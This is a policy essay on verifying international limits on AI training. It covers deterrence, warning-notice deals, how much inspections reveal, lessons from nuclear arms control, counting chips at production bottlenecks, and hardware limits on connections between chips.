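Deterrence is hardest when cheating could bring a decisive gain. A state that expects a secret superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals may value that far more than it fears sanctions or even the bombing of a data centre. As *G* grows and *L* stays the same, the required probability of detection approaches 100%, which no combination of known methods can achieve. The parties can raise *L* with harsher penalties, but a state that wins decisively would never face them.

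They can do more about *G*. If the hidden stock is small and the monitored projects keep advancing, a secret project is less likely to win even if nobody finds it, so its expected gain is lower. The gain also depends on how dangerous a government thinks AI is. One reader in the AI Futures Project's discussion expected neither the United States nor China to attempt a secret project if both were frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal. Another replied that each would still gain from having a system slightly more powerful than the agreed ceiling, however low that ceiling was. If he is right, fear of AI reduces the temptation to cheat but doesn't remove it, and inspections are still needed as a deterrent.

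## Can a rule be rewritten so that it needs less proof?

Better inspections and harsher penalties help enforce an existing promise, but the parties can also make a different one. If they can't show that nobody has a large hidden cluster, they may be able to write a rule that a hidden cluster would undermine less, although such a rule usually protects them less too.

### Warning instead of restraint

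The mildest rule would let both sides train models of any size if they announced large runs first. In *Proving the Negative*, an article in the national-security magazine *War on the Rocks*, Daley (2026) imagines a case where the United States and China keep competing but each wants notice of the other's next big model.

Missing a secret run does less harm under a warning deal than under a ban on large runs. Suppose China trains a model in secret for six months and nobody notices. If the United States had relied on a ban and held back for three years, it could find itself far behind. Under a warning deal, it would have kept building its own models and would lose only the six months' notice. Missing a run well below the size of the announced ones matters even less, because such a run is unlikely to produce a model that surprises anyone.

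A warning deal could set a higher threshold than a ban. A ban has to cover every run that might produce a dangerous model, while a warning deal has to cover only runs big enough to change the balance between the two sides, and that size rises as both build larger models. To exceed a higher threshold, a cheat would need a larger hidden cluster, which outsiders would be more likely to find. Better algorithms would also weaken the rule less, as long as both sides had them. If one side kept a breakthrough secret, a run below the threshold could still change the balance.

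The deal would still need an upper bound. In the version Daley works through, the two governments ban any run above the threshold unless its owner declares it and lets inspectors monitor it. An undeclared run on a hidden cluster would break that rule. Daley proposes that a joint technical body compare reports from the chips with chip inventories and other evidence, and ask for access when it finds a discrepancy.

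The parties could drop the ban on undeclared runs and promise only to let each other check the runs they choose to announce. Positive proofs would then be enough, but a government could keep its most important run secret without violating the agreement.

In either version, the parties give up any limit on AI itself. If the danger is a system that escapes its developer's control, knowing when training began doesn't make the system safer. Notice of training also wouldn't reveal abilities that developers add without a new training run, for example by letting a model reason for longer. Daley admits that the deal suits only some rivals, since a government that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to give notice. The notice must also come early, because if inspectors discover a run after the developer has trained and copied the model, it is too late to warn anyone.

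### What else inspectors learn

Even a warning deal requires some inspection, and inspectors learn more than whether the other side complied. Daley takes this argument from Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). In their model, monitoring must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the monitoring side gains a military advantage worth breaking the deal for. If one side needs more access to be reassured than the other can safely give, there will be no deal, even if both would be better off with one.

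Coe and Vaynman's clearest case is Iraq, which had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. They attribute the obstruction to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown, since the United States was supporting his domestic opponents. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also ran his personal security, so a thorough inspection of it would have shown how to get past his guards. American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide.

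AI data centres create a similar problem, because a cluster that trains commercial models may also run work for an intelligence agency. Daley points out that even a series of reports covering only chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. The inspected side also has to consider what future AI systems could infer from data that inspectors store today.

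In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. Arms control failed for almost every technology that was both hard to tell from its civilian version and widely used across the economy and the armed forces. A technology that is hard to recognise needs closer inspection, and if it is also widely used, that inspection reveals more. Daley places AI computing between missile silos, which are easy to recognise, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

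Rules that need an upper bound on total computing power require the most intrusive inspections. To check a declared data centre, inspectors need access to only one site, and the owner can do its other sensitive work elsewhere. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive places for this reason. To rule out a hidden cluster, inspectors may have to enter any building that could hold one, including buildings on military bases. The United States proposed similar "anytime anywhere" inspections in the early 1980s for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. According to Coe and Vaynman, American policymakers eventually decided they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would have had the same rights in the United States.

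Daley wants checks that separate evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected side confirm what inspectors collected and kept. Cankaya's scheme of giving inspectors only hashes is an attempt at this. Daley considers it unproven that such a separation would hold against a hostile state. The separation also helps only at sites inspectors know about, since a search for unknown ones has to begin by looking inside.

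### Leaving out what nobody can check

Negotiators can avoid some inspections by making the rule cover less. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit the sites of some ambiguous tremors.

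If there had been 50 doubtful tremors a year and inspectors had chosen among them at random, a single secret test would have had a 6% chance of being inspected under the Soviet offer and 14% under the American one. In practice, inspectors would have picked the most suspicious tremors and done better, but neither offer would have given proof that no secret test had taken place. Daley describes both as political judgements about how much doubt to accept.

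Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, then withdrew even the offer of three inspections. He told the American delegation in July that a single inspection would help spies, according to Kimball and Boese (2003), *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. The Soviets also worried that inspections would reveal they had greatly exaggerated how many nuclear weapons they could deliver, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty and finished in less than two weeks.

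The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Like a promise that no hidden cluster exists, the ban covered the whole world, but it didn't require inspectors because outsiders could detect violations without them. A rule can cover every place on Earth and still take little effort to verify if violations are easy to see. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern between the world wars. The great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build and were hard to hide, but not armies or aircraft.

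The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, but nuclear testing continued underground for three more decades. President Kennedy had promised his military chiefs a vigorous underground programme in return for their support. Kimball and Boese add that ending the most visible tests weakened public pressure for a full ban. Governments didn't complete that ban until 1996, and it has still not entered into force. Scientists had meanwhile spent two decades developing and testing the monitoring methods it adopted. An activity left out of a rule may therefore be covered later, but that can take decades.

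A comparable rule for AI might ban any single site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors would only have to rule out sites above that size, which are difficult to hide. But a state could build eleven sites of 90,000 each and, if it could link them without losing efficiency, perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about a month. Large training runs would move to smaller sites, as nuclear tests moved underground.

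Several writers on AI would accept rules with milder omissions. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) expect small amounts of unregistered computing to remain available under their scheme, and would probably exempt gaming processors. Harack and colleagues expect detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons to remain much harder to verify than rules on data centres. A treaty could cover data centres and leave out the weapons, though the weapons might worry the parties most. Leaving out small clusters is safer for now, but will become less safe as algorithms improve.

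### Counting chips at the factory

Negotiations over the missile treaty began with a demand for inspections everywhere, but the United States ended up asking for access to only one production facility. It designed a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the facility was of the banned type, without revealing the technical details of other missiles. Watching production could work for AI chips too, because so few plants make the most advanced ones.

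Koopmanschap and Barten describe four bottlenecks:

- **Lithography.** Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits on silicon.
- **Fabrication.** The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors.
- **High-bandwidth memory.** Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the stacked memory that supplies data to an AI processor quickly enough.
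- **Packaging.** TSMC dominates the process that joins processor and memory into a finished unit, and no other company can match its scale and quality.

Inspectors could compare counts from different stages of production. If each chip needs six memory stacks and the three memory makers ship 60 million, the packaging plants should be able to account for about 10 million chips. If the plants report 9.5 million and blame accidents for the rest, inspectors can ask to see 3 million ruined stacks.

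Production tracking appears in six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, and two would also cap production. Tracking works only if inspectors can show that every new chip reaches a monitored site. If the plants ship 10 million chips in a year and inspectors find all but 10,000 of them installed, nobody can have hidden more than 10,000 of that year's chips from those plants. This is an upper bound, but it is fairly easy to prove because inspectors start from a complete list.

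The count limits growth but leaves out any chips a party hid before counting began, and each year of delay adds another year of uncounted chips. Ansari also warns that the period in which a few companies control production is ending, so a count that starts late may have to cover many more plants.

Inspectors also have to rule out a secret factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build one for frontier chips today, because such plants are too large and complex. Secret factories would become more feasible if a small number of simpler chips were enough to break the rule. Even then, they expect the factory to be easier to find than the cluster it supplied, so hidden clusters would become a problem for inspectors first.

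Counting chips as they leave the factory doesn't show who ends up with them. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports an allegation that Huawei obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. If the allegation is true, TSMC could have had an exact count of the chips it made and still been wrong about who was getting them. Inspectors would need to track each chip from the factory to the building where it runs.

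Chinese production is the largest gap in a count at TSMC, which will miss any chips made in Chinese plants. If those plants added 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, the unmonitored stock would grow by that amount however carefully inspectors monitored production in Taiwan. Huawei's sales don't show how many chips Chinese plants can make, because some of the accelerators it sells in China may contain processors from the alleged TSMC purchases.

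Other governments can slow Chinese production by withholding machines and memory, but they can't count what China makes without Beijing's permission. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any plant that inspectors can't track, but in China that would also need the government's consent. Beijing would have reason to hesitate, because inspectors inside a plant might learn how many of its chips work, which would tell American officials how well their export controls were succeeding. A simple counter at the gate would reveal less, but it would still show the plant's total output.

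### Limits built into the chips

Once inspectors are in the factory, they can check how the chips are built as well as how many there are. In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, discussed limits on the connections between chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* examined the idea in more detail later that year. In one version, the fixed set, each chip accepts fast connections only from a fixed group of other chips. Another allows connections outside the group but keeps them slow.

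Limits on fast connections between chips work even if nobody knows how many chips a party has. If each chip accepts fast connections only from the 127 others in its set, a smuggler with 100,000 chips has at most 781 complete clusters of 128 and can't join them into a larger fast one. Proof of the chips' design, together with confidence that nobody has altered them, is therefore enough to establish the maximum size of any fast cluster they can form.

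It doesn't limit how long a set can run. The table shows how long one set of H100s would take to reach each of three training limits at 40% utilisation.

| Chips in the set | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 50 years | 5,000 years |
| 128 | 226 days | 6 years | 620 years |
| 1,024 | 28 days | 283 days | 77 years |

Sets of 128 chips would protect a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP very well, but an owner could pass a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP with a single set in under eight months. Regulators would also have to shrink the sets as chips got faster. A set of 128 Nvidia B200s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 100 days.

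Connections between sets can be slow because answering questions moves much less data than training does. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and an outside link that can carry text but not gradients, the corrections to a model's weights that chips exchange during training. If a set reads and writes a million tokens (words or parts of words) a second, at four bytes each, it needs 32 megabits per second, so a link of 100 megabits per second is ample.

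Suppose the owner wants several sets to train one model with 100 billion weights, using two bytes for each correction. Sending all the corrections once, 200 gigabytes, over the same link takes about 4.4 hours. In a run with 10,000 such exchanges, the data transfers would take about five years.

A better training method could remove most of that delay. If the sets worked separately and exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, the run would need 20 exchanges and spend less than four days waiting for them. This is a serious weakness if training across distant data centres becomes as efficient as Harack and colleagues assume. Regulators would then have to keep slowing the links until the restrictions interfered with ordinary use.

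Legitimate users would face some problems even before then. Loading a one-terabyte model over a 100-megabit link would take about 22 hours. Scientists who needed thousands of chips for one climate simulation would have to get an exemption or buy other hardware. Repairs would also be awkward, because the remaining chips in a set would not work with a replacement unless the maker had a secure way to change the set. At the American supercomputing centre's replacement rate, a set of 128 would lose a chip about every 21 months. Smugglers would try to abuse the replacement procedure to build larger sets. Some owners might still welcome stronger hardware security, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests could also help protect their models and training data from theft.

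Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include limits on bandwidth or delay. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends a similar approach for American exports, including selling chips in fixed sets, but expects some hardware controls to need years of research before they are secure. Inspectors who could visit a data centre might impose slow links sooner. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that this would take only minor changes to existing technology.

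Controls inside the chip are further from ready. Ansari ranks hardware enforcement among the least mature mechanisms he reviewed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip controls and another 4 years to get enough of them into use, for a total of about 5.5 to 8 years. H100 chips already have counters that record how much data passes over their links, but the counters were designed for finding faults, and a determined owner could tamper with them.

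Aarne and Petrie propose putting a separate processor beside each AI chip, inside a casing that detects tampering, to enforce the rules the parties agreed on. Inspectors from rival blocs would watch the factories and test perhaps one finished device in a thousand. If someone added 1,000 altered devices, the tests would have a 63% chance of including at least one. Buyers would receive a random selection of devices, so a cheat couldn't count on getting the altered ones.

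Chips without these controls would remain unrestricted. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state could secretly make such chips, or stockpile ones it bought legally, and then train a forbidden model on them. It could also use restricted sets to generate training data for a model trained on unrestricted chips. These risks don't matter to an exporter that sells fixed sets to a Chinese hospital and only wants to know how large a fast cluster those sets could form. But a worldwide training limit would still have to deal with the millions of AI chips that companies bought before these controls existed.
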